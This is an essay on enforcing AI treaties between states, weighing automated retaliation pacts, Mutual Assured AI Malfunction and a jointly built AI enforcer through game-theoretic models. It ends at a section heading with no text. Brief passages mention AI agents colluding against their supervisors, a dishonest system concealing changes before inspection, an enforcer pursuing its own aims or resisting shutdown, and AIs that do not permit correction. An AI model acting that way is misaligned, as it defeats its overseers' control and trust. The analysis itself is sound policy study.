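# Enforcing Treaties Between States: Separate Automated Retaliation or One Shared AI Enforcer

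## The problem of enforcing a treaty between states

A treaty is an agreement that states accept as binding. Enforcement is whatever makes a state keep the treaty when it would gain by breaking it. Within a country, enforcement comes mainly from courts and police. If a firm breaks a contract, a judge can order it to pay, and bailiffs can collect the money if it refuses. States have no such power above them. The International Court of Justice can rule on a dispute between states that accept its jurisdiction, but it cannot force them to comply. When a state ignores a ruling, the other side can only turn to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto. Enforcement of treaties on arms or dangerous technology therefore depends mostly on what the members themselves will do to a member that cheats.

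States may want to limit AI by treaty, and AI could also help them enforce the limits. Proposals for AI enforcement differ in who holds the power to punish. In a retaliation pact, each state runs its own automated system that punishes violations by the others. With a shared enforcer, the treaty's members jointly build and oversee one AI system that can punish any of them. Divided enforcement is a compromise in which a common body decides whether a violation occurred and the states carry out the punishment. No state has adopted any of these arrangements for AI.

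### Why states break or refuse deals that they prefer

The usual account of why agreements between states fail comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) begins with the puzzle of why wars keep happening. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that leaves both better off.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) sets out the puzzle in a small model. Two states, A and B, divide a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, A wins with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from a war. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. A then expects 0.48 and B expects 0.32. B could instead offer A 0.48 and keep 0.52, which is better for B than fighting by 0.2, the amount the war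 would have destroyed. B gains from such an offer whenever d is above zero, however strong A is.

An older answer to the puzzle, which Fearon traced to the theorist Kenneth Waltz, is that wars occur because of anarchy, meaning that no authority above states exists to prevent them. Fearon thought this true but incomplete, because it does not explain why a state would choose force over a less destructive deal. He concluded that only two explanations are convincing for rational states. The first is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reason to misrepresent both to get better terms, so the two sides may miss a deal that exists. The second is the commitment problem. Both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it, and nothing binds that state to its word. Fearon allowed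 that a prize nobody can split might also cause a war, though he pointed out that states can usually take turns, draw lots or pay each other off. Powell classed disputes over such prizes as commitment problems too, since the states would still prefer some agreement to fighting if they could trust each other to honor it.

A commitment problem can arise even when a government sincerely intends to keep its promise. Its rival considers how hard the promise will be to keep in three years, perhaps under a different government, and discounts it accordingly. The problem therefore explains why states refuse to sign treaties as well as why they violate them. A state that expects the other side to cheat next year has little reason to sign this year, and many of the treaties that fail for this reason are never written.

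The distinction matters for enforcement because inspections help with private information, while penalties help with commitment by changing what a state will want to do later. Powell gave reasons to doubt that information alone would be enough. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, even though the two sides generally know each other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting. In 1939 Britain became less willing to settle because it had become more certain of what Hitler wanted. By the same reasoning, a treaty with perfect inspectors but no penalty could collapse even if every party could see the violation.

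Powell also warned that "commitment problem" can become a label for anything that goes wrong between states. He therefore looked for a specific mechanism, and found that large, rapid shifts of power are a common one. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to rivalry in AI and gives more weight to commitment problems.

These models treat each state as a single rational actor. Fearon set aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he thought such cases very important in practice. A penalty that would deter a unified rational state might not deter a leader who expects other people to bear it.

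### The four jobs of enforcement

Suppose states A and B agree to cap the computing power that either may use to train an AI model, and a data center in B then draws twice the electricity that B declared for it. Somebody has to detect the extra power use. Somebody has to judge whether it fed a forbidden training run or served ordinary customers. If B did break the cap, somebody has to choose a punishment, such as a formal protest, a year without imported chips, a cyberattack on the data center, or A's withdrawal from the cap. Finally, somebody has to carry out the punishment.

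Enforcement involves several jobs, which can go very differently. Detection worked well in some nuclear treaties. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile and allowed the SS-25, but the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, and experts on both sides could check the readings against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because researchers who try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal structure cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

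That objection is strongest against rules about how a model may behave. A cap on computing power is easier to check, because large data centers need chips, electricity and cooling, all of which leave physical traces. But these traces show only that the machines are running. Determining what they are running takes judgment, and a state under suspicion will usually have an innocent explanation.

The three arrangements give the four jobs to different hands:

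| Job | Retaliation pact | Shared enforcer | Divided enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Each state, with its own sensors and intelligence | The common AI system | The common body, usually with data from members |
| Judging | Each state's own system | The common AI system | The common body |
| Deciding on a punishment | Each state's own system, under rules that the state fixed beforehand | The common AI system, within its mandate | Depends on the design: the common body may set or cap the penalty, or leave it to the states |
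| Carrying it out | Each state | The common AI system, with means that the members hand over | Each state |

A government can automate one of these jobs without automating the rest. It could let software monitor every data center on Earth and still leave the decision to punish with its president. Individual states could also do all four jobs without any automation. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. The proposal becomes a retaliation pact in the full sense only if machines decide on the sabotage and carry it out.

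### When a treaty enforces itself

Whoever does the four jobs, a violator has to lose more from the punishment than it gains from the violation. A simple game shows how much more. In each period, which could be a year, A and B each decide whether to comply with the cap or violate it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
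| **A violates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are illustrative and stand for whatever the two governments value, such as security, income and a lower risk of an accident with a powerful model. If both comply, each gets 3. If only one violates, it gets 5 because it pulls ahead while the other holds back, and the other gets 0. If both violate, they race and get 1 each.

If the game is played once, A does better by violating whatever B does. Violating gets A 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B violates. The same is true for B, so both violate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simple case of the commitment problem, because even if A and B promise to comply, each still gains by breaking the promise.

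Repetition changes this, because what a state does now can affect how the other treats it later. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a state values a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period is worth 2.7 now.

Now let both states follow a trigger strategy, a rule to comply until a signal of violation appears and then to punish. In the harshest version the punishment lasts forever: after one violation, the other state abandons the cap and never returns to it. A state that always complies gets

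3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A state that violates gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later period, because both now violate:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as violating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a violator gains in the period when it cheats, and the denominator is the cheating payoff minus the payoff under punishment. At a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 30 and violating 14. At 0.5, each is worth 6. At 0.4, violating is worth 5.67 and complying 5, so the treaty fails even though both states know exactly what punishment will follow.

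Above the threshold, the treaty is a self-enforcing agreement. Each party keeps it without a court because breaking it would lose that party more in later rounds than it would gain now. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once A expects B to violate from now on, A's best reply is to violate too. Within the game, A therefore sacrifices nothing by carrying out the punishment.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from violating alone were 9 instead of 5, the states would need a discount factor of at least 0.75. If outside sanctions lowered the punished payoff from 1 to 0, a discount factor of 0.4 would be enough. With the original payoffs, punishing for a single period can never deter a state that discounts the future at all, because the violator gains 2 now and loses 2 later. Punishing for two periods deters a state whose discount factor is at least about 0.62.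 A treaty designer might still prefer a shorter punishment to a permanent one, because a single false alarm under permanent punishment ends the agreement for good.

The discount factor reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement lasts long enough for the punishment to matter. Suppose a leader values next year at 95 percent of this year but gives the treaty only an even chance of surviving until then, for reasons unrelated to cheating. The effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and that leader would cheat. A fixed end date weakens deterrence even more. If A and B both know that the treaty ends after year ten, nothing can deter a violation in that year. Complying in year nine then protects no future cooperation, so nothing deters a violation in that year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real treaties do have end dates, but cooperation presumably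 doesn't collapse from the first year because nobody is sure whether the parties will renew.

The model also assumes that every violation is detected, that punishment begins in the next period, and that no single violation is large enough to settle the rivalry permanently. If any of these assumptions fails, the threshold is higher than 0.5.

### What the folk theorem permits

The training cap is a special case of the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. If the parties are patient enough and can see one another's actions, repeated play can sustain almost any pattern of behavior that gives each party more, on average, than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the example, a state that always violates gets at least 1, so any workable arrangement that averages more than 1 for each state can hold if the discount factor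 is high enough.

This is encouraging, because it means that states can cooperate without a court in a very wide range of situations. But bad arrangements can be stable too. Consider a treaty under which B complies every year while A complies only every other year. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If both states would abandon the cap forever after any departure from this pattern, then at a discount factor of 0.9 neither gains by departing. The arrangement is unfair to B, but B will keep to it because the alternative is 1 a year. The race in which both violate every year is also stable, at any discount factor, because a state that complied alone would only hurt itself.

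The folk theorem describes which outcomes can last, but it gives no reason to expect the fair outcome over the lopsided one, or either of them over the race. Which one the states reach depends on the text of the treaty, the history between them, or the bargaining power each had in the negotiations. This result is uncomfortable for anyone designing an enforcement system, because a threat that reliably enforces a fair treaty will enforce an unfair one just as reliably.

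### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China, the two states with the most advanced AI, are holding talks on AI but have signed no binding agreement. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. They held the first session in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides planned another round for November and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Around the same time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

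The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI that week, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. All of this contributes very little to the four jobs of enforcement. An incident channel helps with detection only when a state chooses to report its own trouble. Nobody has agreed on who would judge or punish a violation, and no cap exists yet.

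After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed there that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Software that answered a treaty violation with a missile strike on its own would plainly go against that understanding, whether one state or all of them ran it. An automatic halt to chip shipments probably would not. Cyberattacks on data centers fall somewhere in between, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

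Specialists do not expect a quick move to anything stronger. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) judged that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. He would have each country make its own systems safer out of self-interest and use the dialogue to learn what the other is doing, with any binding deal as a bonus. He may well be right about the near term, though he conceded that this approach could prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. Fujimoto and Benz, who come from arms control, think neither that field's diplomacy nor its verification tools are ready for military AI. The nuclear model they would like to learn from is itself in poor shape. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

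Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.

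## The case for each state running its own retaliation system

A state that joins a retaliation pact keeps its weapons, its sanctions and the software that would trigger them. It promises only that its system will punish a member that breaks the treaty. This makes the pact easier to accept for governments that guard their independence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field), Delaney describes continued sovereignty as most countries' highest priority. He expects China to take large risks to protect its own.

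A shared enforcer is hard to reconcile with that priority. It would need enough power to hurt the United States or China, and that power could be used for other purposes. One member or the engineers who built it might gain control of it, or the AI might pursue aims of its own. Any of these would count as capture, and the members would already have given up some of their means to resist it. Delaney doubts that a country approaching a decisive military lead could commit in advance not to abuse it, because the usual international pressure would stop working on that country. An enforcer's founding charter might fail to restrain it for the same reason, whereas a government that comes to distrust its own retaliation system can switch it off.

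Separate systems also make it less likely, at least in principle, that a violation will go unanswered. Suppose one of five states in a pact cheats, and each of the other four has a system with a one-in-ten chance of failing to respond. If the failures are independent, all four systems fail together once in 10,000 cases, while a single enforcer with the same failure rate fails once in ten. The advantage shrinks if the systems share sensors or software, and it disappears in a pact between two states, where only the victim's system can respond. Each additional system can also raise false alarms.

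A retaliation pact can also start small. One government can announce that it will stop chip exports to any country whose data centers exceed a stated size, and set up a system that does so. Others can respond with rules of their own. They still need a shared understanding of what counts as a violation, since otherwise each will punish conduct that the others think legal, but they can develop it gradually. Before a shared enforcer can punish anyone, however, its members have to agree on who builds it, what it may punish and how they would replace it, and keep trusting one another while they build it. Being able to start with less agreement is a practical advantage while Washington and Beijing have agreed on little more than a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

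### What a faster response buys

States could run such a pact without automation. The main benefit of automating it is speed, and the running example shows how much that speed matters.

The threshold of 0.5 assumed that punishment begins one period after the violation. In practice detection, judgment and the choice of a punishment all take time, and the violator profits in the meantime. Call the number of periods in which it profits the response lag, L. The violator gets 5 in each of the first L periods and 1 in every period after that:

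5(1 + δ + … + δᴸ⁻¹) + δᴸ + δᴸ⁺¹ + … = (5 − 4δᴸ)/(1 − δ).

Compliance is still worth 3/(1 − δ). It is at least as good as violating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᴸ, and so

δᴸ ≥ 0.5.

The pact survives only if punishment starts before waiting has cut the value of a payoff by half. With a lag of one period, this is the old threshold. For a state with a discount factor of 0.9, the share of a payoff's value that remains after a lag of L periods, δᴸ, is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the pact survives a lag of up to six.

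For each lag, the table gives the lowest discount factor at which the pact holds, assuming that states punish a violation by all abandoning the cap, which cuts the violator's payoff from 3 to 1. The last column gives the smallest permanent penalty that would deter a state with a discount factor of 0.9, measured as a loss per period from the compliance payoff of 3.

| Response lag in periods | Lowest discount factor that sustains the pact | Smallest penalty per period that deters at 0.9 |
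|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 2.65 |

Faster punishment can therefore make a pact work among less patient governments. If punishment takes six periods to arrive, the pact holds only among governments that care a good deal about the distant future, but with a delay of one period it can include a government that values the next period barely half as much as the current one, perhaps because its leader expects to be out of office.

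Faster retaliation can also be milder and still deter. If it comes eight periods after a violation, even the collapse of the whole treaty is too weak a penalty, because the violator loses 2 a period and deterrence requires a loss of 2.65. If it comes after one period, a penalty of 0.22 is enough. A tariff or a suspension of chip deliveries might be that large, and a government could risk imposing it automatically because an error would do limited damage. I expect most of the practical value of automation to come from making small punishments work.

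Faster retaliation does not help if a single violation settles the contest at once. Automation also removes only the delay between detecting a violation and punishing it. Suppose detection takes five periods and governments then argue for four more. At a discount factor of 0.9, this nine-period lag is too long to sustain the pact. Software that punishes immediately after detection cuts the lag to five periods, which is short enough. But if detection alone takes seven periods, the pact fails however fast the software acts.

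Detecting a violation may well be the slow part of enforcement. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. The developers partly credited better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite pictures of data centers. Automation therefore helps more with enforcing a cap on computing power, because the system can take data directly from electricity meters and chip registers.

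### Programs that can read one another

Everything so far depends on being able to punish later. Software offers another route to cooperation, because one program can inspect another before either acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described this possibility in 2004. He used the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither side could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates his simplest example, a program known as CliqueBot.

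Suppose A and B play the treaty game once. Each submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's text before choosing. One such program, CliqueBot, complies if the other program's text is identical to its own and violates otherwise. When both states submit CliqueBot, both programs comply and each state gets 3.

If B submits any program whose text differs from CliqueBot's, A's program violates. B then gets 1 if its own program violates and 0 if it complies, so it can never get more than 1 by switching. The same holds for A. Both therefore comply in a single encounter, with the same payoffs that ruled out cooperation before, and the discount factor plays no part. This result depends on each state running the program it submitted. If B could swap programs after A had read the first one, the two would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

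CliqueBot is far too brittle for a treaty because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Renaming a variable would end the cooperation, as would one state installing a security patch a day before the other. Rival militaries would also be unlikely to run the same code.

Later programs respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will comply with it. If it finds one, it complies, and otherwise it violates. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it never complies with a program that will violate.

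Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot comply with each other if the search allows long enough proofs, even though each complies only if it can prove that the other will. Their reasoning uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs comply". If there were a short enough proof of it, each program would find the proof and comply, which would make the statement true. The system can establish this from the code, so by the theorem it can prove that both comply, and each program finds the proof.

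A program could also simulate its opponent and copy its action. If two programs simply do this to each other, they never finish, because each simulation contains another. Caspar Oesterheld solved this by giving each program a small probability of complying without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

States would seldom show each other everything, so their programs would usually have only partial information about one another. In experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. More transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and it also produced more cooperation in a simulated population where programs that earned higher payoffs became more common. They saw this as a danger because they worried that AI agents might collude against the people supervising them, but for a treaty it is an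 argument for openness.

Even very short programs can behave unexpectedly, though. Critch and colleagues found designs that cooperate where one would expect them to defect. They left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Although each program is only a few lines long, Duclaux and colleagues did not settle the question until November 2026. A foreign ministry would have reason to hesitate before letting much longer programs decide on sanctions.

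A more basic objection is that modern AI systems are neural networks, and researchers can hardly prove what such a network will do in a crisis when they cannot yet give inspectors agreed evidence of what it is doing now. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä thinks advanced systems may stay as opaque to one another as human brains are. She points out that researchers still mostly don't understand the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they have a map of its connections.

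Leskelä considers several ways around the problem. Advanced systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read if transparency brought them better deals, or engineers might build them from modules that others could check one at a time. She has doubts about both, because a system could change something in its surroundings before it opened itself to inspection, and a dishonest system could put trustworthy modules to dishonest use. She is more hopeful about simple automatic devices whose workings are plain from the outside, such as a mechanism that responds to a sensor in one fixed way. These devices suit threats better than complicated bargains, and they work poorly in unforeseen situations.

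A retaliation pact could borrow this idea by keeping the trigger separate from the AI. The states would publish a short rule that rivals could read and test, for example that chip deliveries stop for a month once a data center's power use passes a limit. This works as long as the rule refers to something a meter can measure. If deliveries instead stop when a neural network concludes that B has trained a forbidden model, states can't predict the network's verdict from reading the rule. For now, program equilibrium supports simple pacts with physical limits but offers little support for more ambitious ones.

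### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The current proposal closest to a retaliation pact is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose it in *Superintelligence Strategy* to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state, and that if the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage a threatening project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting one.

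The threats form an escalation ladder that starts with covert operations to spoil a training run. It then rises to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step, the target can back down and the attacker can find out whether a milder measure is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the ladder to one another in advance and to build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections.

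MAIM shares the retaliation pact's main political attraction, because each state uses its own means and nobody has to found an institution. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, though more stable forms would include verification and enforcement.

MAIM leaves each decision to people, and its sabotage comes before the feared event, whereas an automated pact punishes a violation that has already happened. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since a government that expects sabotage from somewhere already has a reason to hold back.

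In the running example, suppose sabotage succeeds with probability q and, within the same period, cuts the violator's payoff from 5 to 1. Violating is then worth 5 − 4q on average. Once q reaches 0.5, that is no more than the 3 from complying, so sabotage would deter cheating even in a single encounter.

### What the critics say

That calculation assumes that states whose cheating fails end up worse off than states that never cheated. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) dispute this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by racing and being sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the example, a sabotaged violator would then fall back to 3 instead of 1. Violating would be worth 5 − 2q, so only sabotage that never failed could deter it.

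Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. They add that its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures by its rivals. If they are right, the violator ends up below 3, and the case for MAIM depends on how far below.

The case for separate retaliation also depends on how often sabotage would work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that most attacks would only cause delay, because developers could restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese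 sides regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this slowed both projects without stopping them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

These weaknesses might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be ballistic attack, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a narrow workable range in which security is good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet poor enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. They count the limited need for cooperation as an advantage of such a regime, but rate its risk of war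 as high.

Other objections concern the line that would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a missile launch is a distinct event that satellites can see, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which might clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI that does AI research fully autonomously. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

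Such ambiguity may work for a government that can weigh each case as it comes, but an automated system needs a condition that a machine can check. MIRI thinks a line at automated research would come too late anyway, because little time might pass between the ordinary use of AI in programming and a decisive advantage. It suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. That line would delay some of the benefits of AI, but states could monitor it and an automated pact could apply it.

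MIRI also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when sabotage is justified. They could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but MIRI considers this a form of blackmail that states would resist.

The attacker has its own reasons to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the RAND view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also quotes the commentary's warning that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the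 other for signs of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes war more likely, but they argue that the race itself would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make rash attacks less likely.

Delaney's later essay tries to put numbers on the dispute. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are personal judgments, but they suggest that rivalry is far from certain to lead to MAIM, although supporters sometimes describe the result as automatic.

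Another of Mazarr's criticisms supports the retaliation pact. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace, he argues, because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike and both could always hit back, whereas MAIM is built on striking first. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect their infrastructure so that attacks would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, without slowing American AI. A retaliation pact that waits for a violation is closer than MAIM to the nuclear model that Mazarr admires. It gives up the chance to stop a dangerous project in advance, but no state has to attack based on a guess about what its rival is about to achieve.

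### Whether fear of conflict is enforcement enough

States that already fear the consequences of a violation may not need a retaliation system. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue this for treaties on superintelligence, in response to calls for a treaty backed by airstrikes on illegal data centers. A race to build superintelligence would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the technology, and even in the winning state, a few people might use it to escape democratic control. Once leaders understand this, Katzke and Futerman write, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough."

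Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on replacing the prisoner's dilemma with what they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so a state races only if it fears that its rival will. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

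They doubt that automated retaliation would add much. They write that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. On this view, states that see the danger don't need a retaliation pact, and a pact wouldn't stop a state that believes it must race to survive.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that leaders see the danger in the same way. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how restraint could break down. In it, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China builds it first, with results at least as bad from the American point of view. The United States therefore builds it. Trump's opposition to global AI regulation in November 2026 does not suggest that fear of a race already restrains the US government.

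The argument also applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A state that secretly exceeds a cap on computing power by a fifth may gain something useful without causing a war or losing control of its AI. The prisoner's dilemma remains the better model for violations like that, and a fast, modest penalty is still useful against them.

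## The case for one enforcer built together

Under a retaliation pact, each state judges the others with its own software. Suppose four members examine the same ambiguous data center, and each system independently has a 70 percent chance of calling the activity there a violation. All four agree in only about a quarter of such cases (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.25). In the rest, some members punish a state that others consider innocent, and the accused state can plausibly treat the punishment as a breach of the treaty. A shared enforcer may also be wrong, but it gives a single verdict that all the members promised in advance to accept, so they know which reading of the treaty applies.

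The shared enforcer also helps states that cannot punish cheaters on their own. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, deterring a cheater requires a loss of at least 0.22 in every later period. If the victim is a small country that can impose a loss of only 0.1 per period, A still gains by cheating it. Stronger members could step in, but each would rather leave the expense and danger to others, and a government that depends on A's trade or faces an election will find reasons to wait. An enforcer that can impose a loss of 0.5 per period deters A from cheating any member.

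A shared enforcer could also save its members money. Suppose each state spends 0.3 per period on forces and sensors aimed at the other members. A retaliation pact then yields each state 2.7 per period instead of 3, and the spending can never stop because the threat from those forces holds the pact together. Under a shared enforcer, members could disband most of these forces and keep whatever remained of the 0.3 after paying for the enforcer.

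### From merging AIs to uniting states

The idea started as a way for AIs to cooperate. The computer engineer Wei Dai set it out in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which compares two AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and deal with not knowing what the other side knows. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but their owners then have to keep checking that the managers serve them. Dai thought AIs could merge without this continual checking. They would build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, which score how good each AI finds an outcome, and give it everything they owned. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

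The treaty game shows why a merger would work. If the merged AI controls what both states do and gives their payoffs equal weight, the average payoff is 3 when both comply, 2.5 when only A violates, and 1 when both violate. The AI therefore chooses compliance, and no commitment problem arises because only one party is left to decide. But if A's payoffs have a weight above 0.6, the AI will choose to have A violate while B complies. States that merged their interests in this way would therefore have to settle their whole rivalry in a single negotiation over the weights.

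Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a "singleton", a single decision-maker. He also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. They might need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done so, and once only two groups remained, there would be no third party left. The United States and China are in a similar position, with no third party that both trust.

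One side might also cheat after the new AI was ready, by keeping its own assets while the other handed over everything. Participants in an online discussion of the idea proposed that A and B program the new AI to act exactly as A would if B fails to transfer its assets, and exactly as B would if A fails. The AI carries out the joint plan only when both have transferred, so neither loses by going first. The participants admitted they were assuming the necessary technology would exist.

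Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea closer to politics as "unification by treaty", in which rival powers with advanced AI agree to form a single order instead of competing indefinitely. Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, and pointed out a conflict with human control. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly cannot merge with one that does not, or that does so on different terms. A shared enforcer has the same difficulty, because a violator will switch it off before the punishment arrives if any member can do so, but a faulty enforcer will keep running if no member can stop it.

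By 2026 the argument was about states directly. It started from the commitment problem, especially the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power fights a rising one while it still can. The American states and the members of the European Union handled such problems by creating an authority above themselves. Rival great powers have never done this, because no institution seemed safe enough to hold the force needed to bind them. Advocates of a shared enforcer think AI could change that, because people might be able to build a system that follows a fixed set of rules indefinitely, and no human institution can promise to do so.

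This would require advanced AIs that could work out the deal and political leaders who trusted them to do it. Advocates expect trust to grow as leaders come to rely on AI systems throughout their armies and economies. Small agreements could then expand quickly, because each state would rather settle a question for good than leave it open to a later challenge. That permanence is also dangerous, because the settlement would serve whoever held power at the time. If the AIs obeyed leaders personally, a few leaders could use the enforcer to dispossess everyone else permanently.

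### Checking promises or punishing violations

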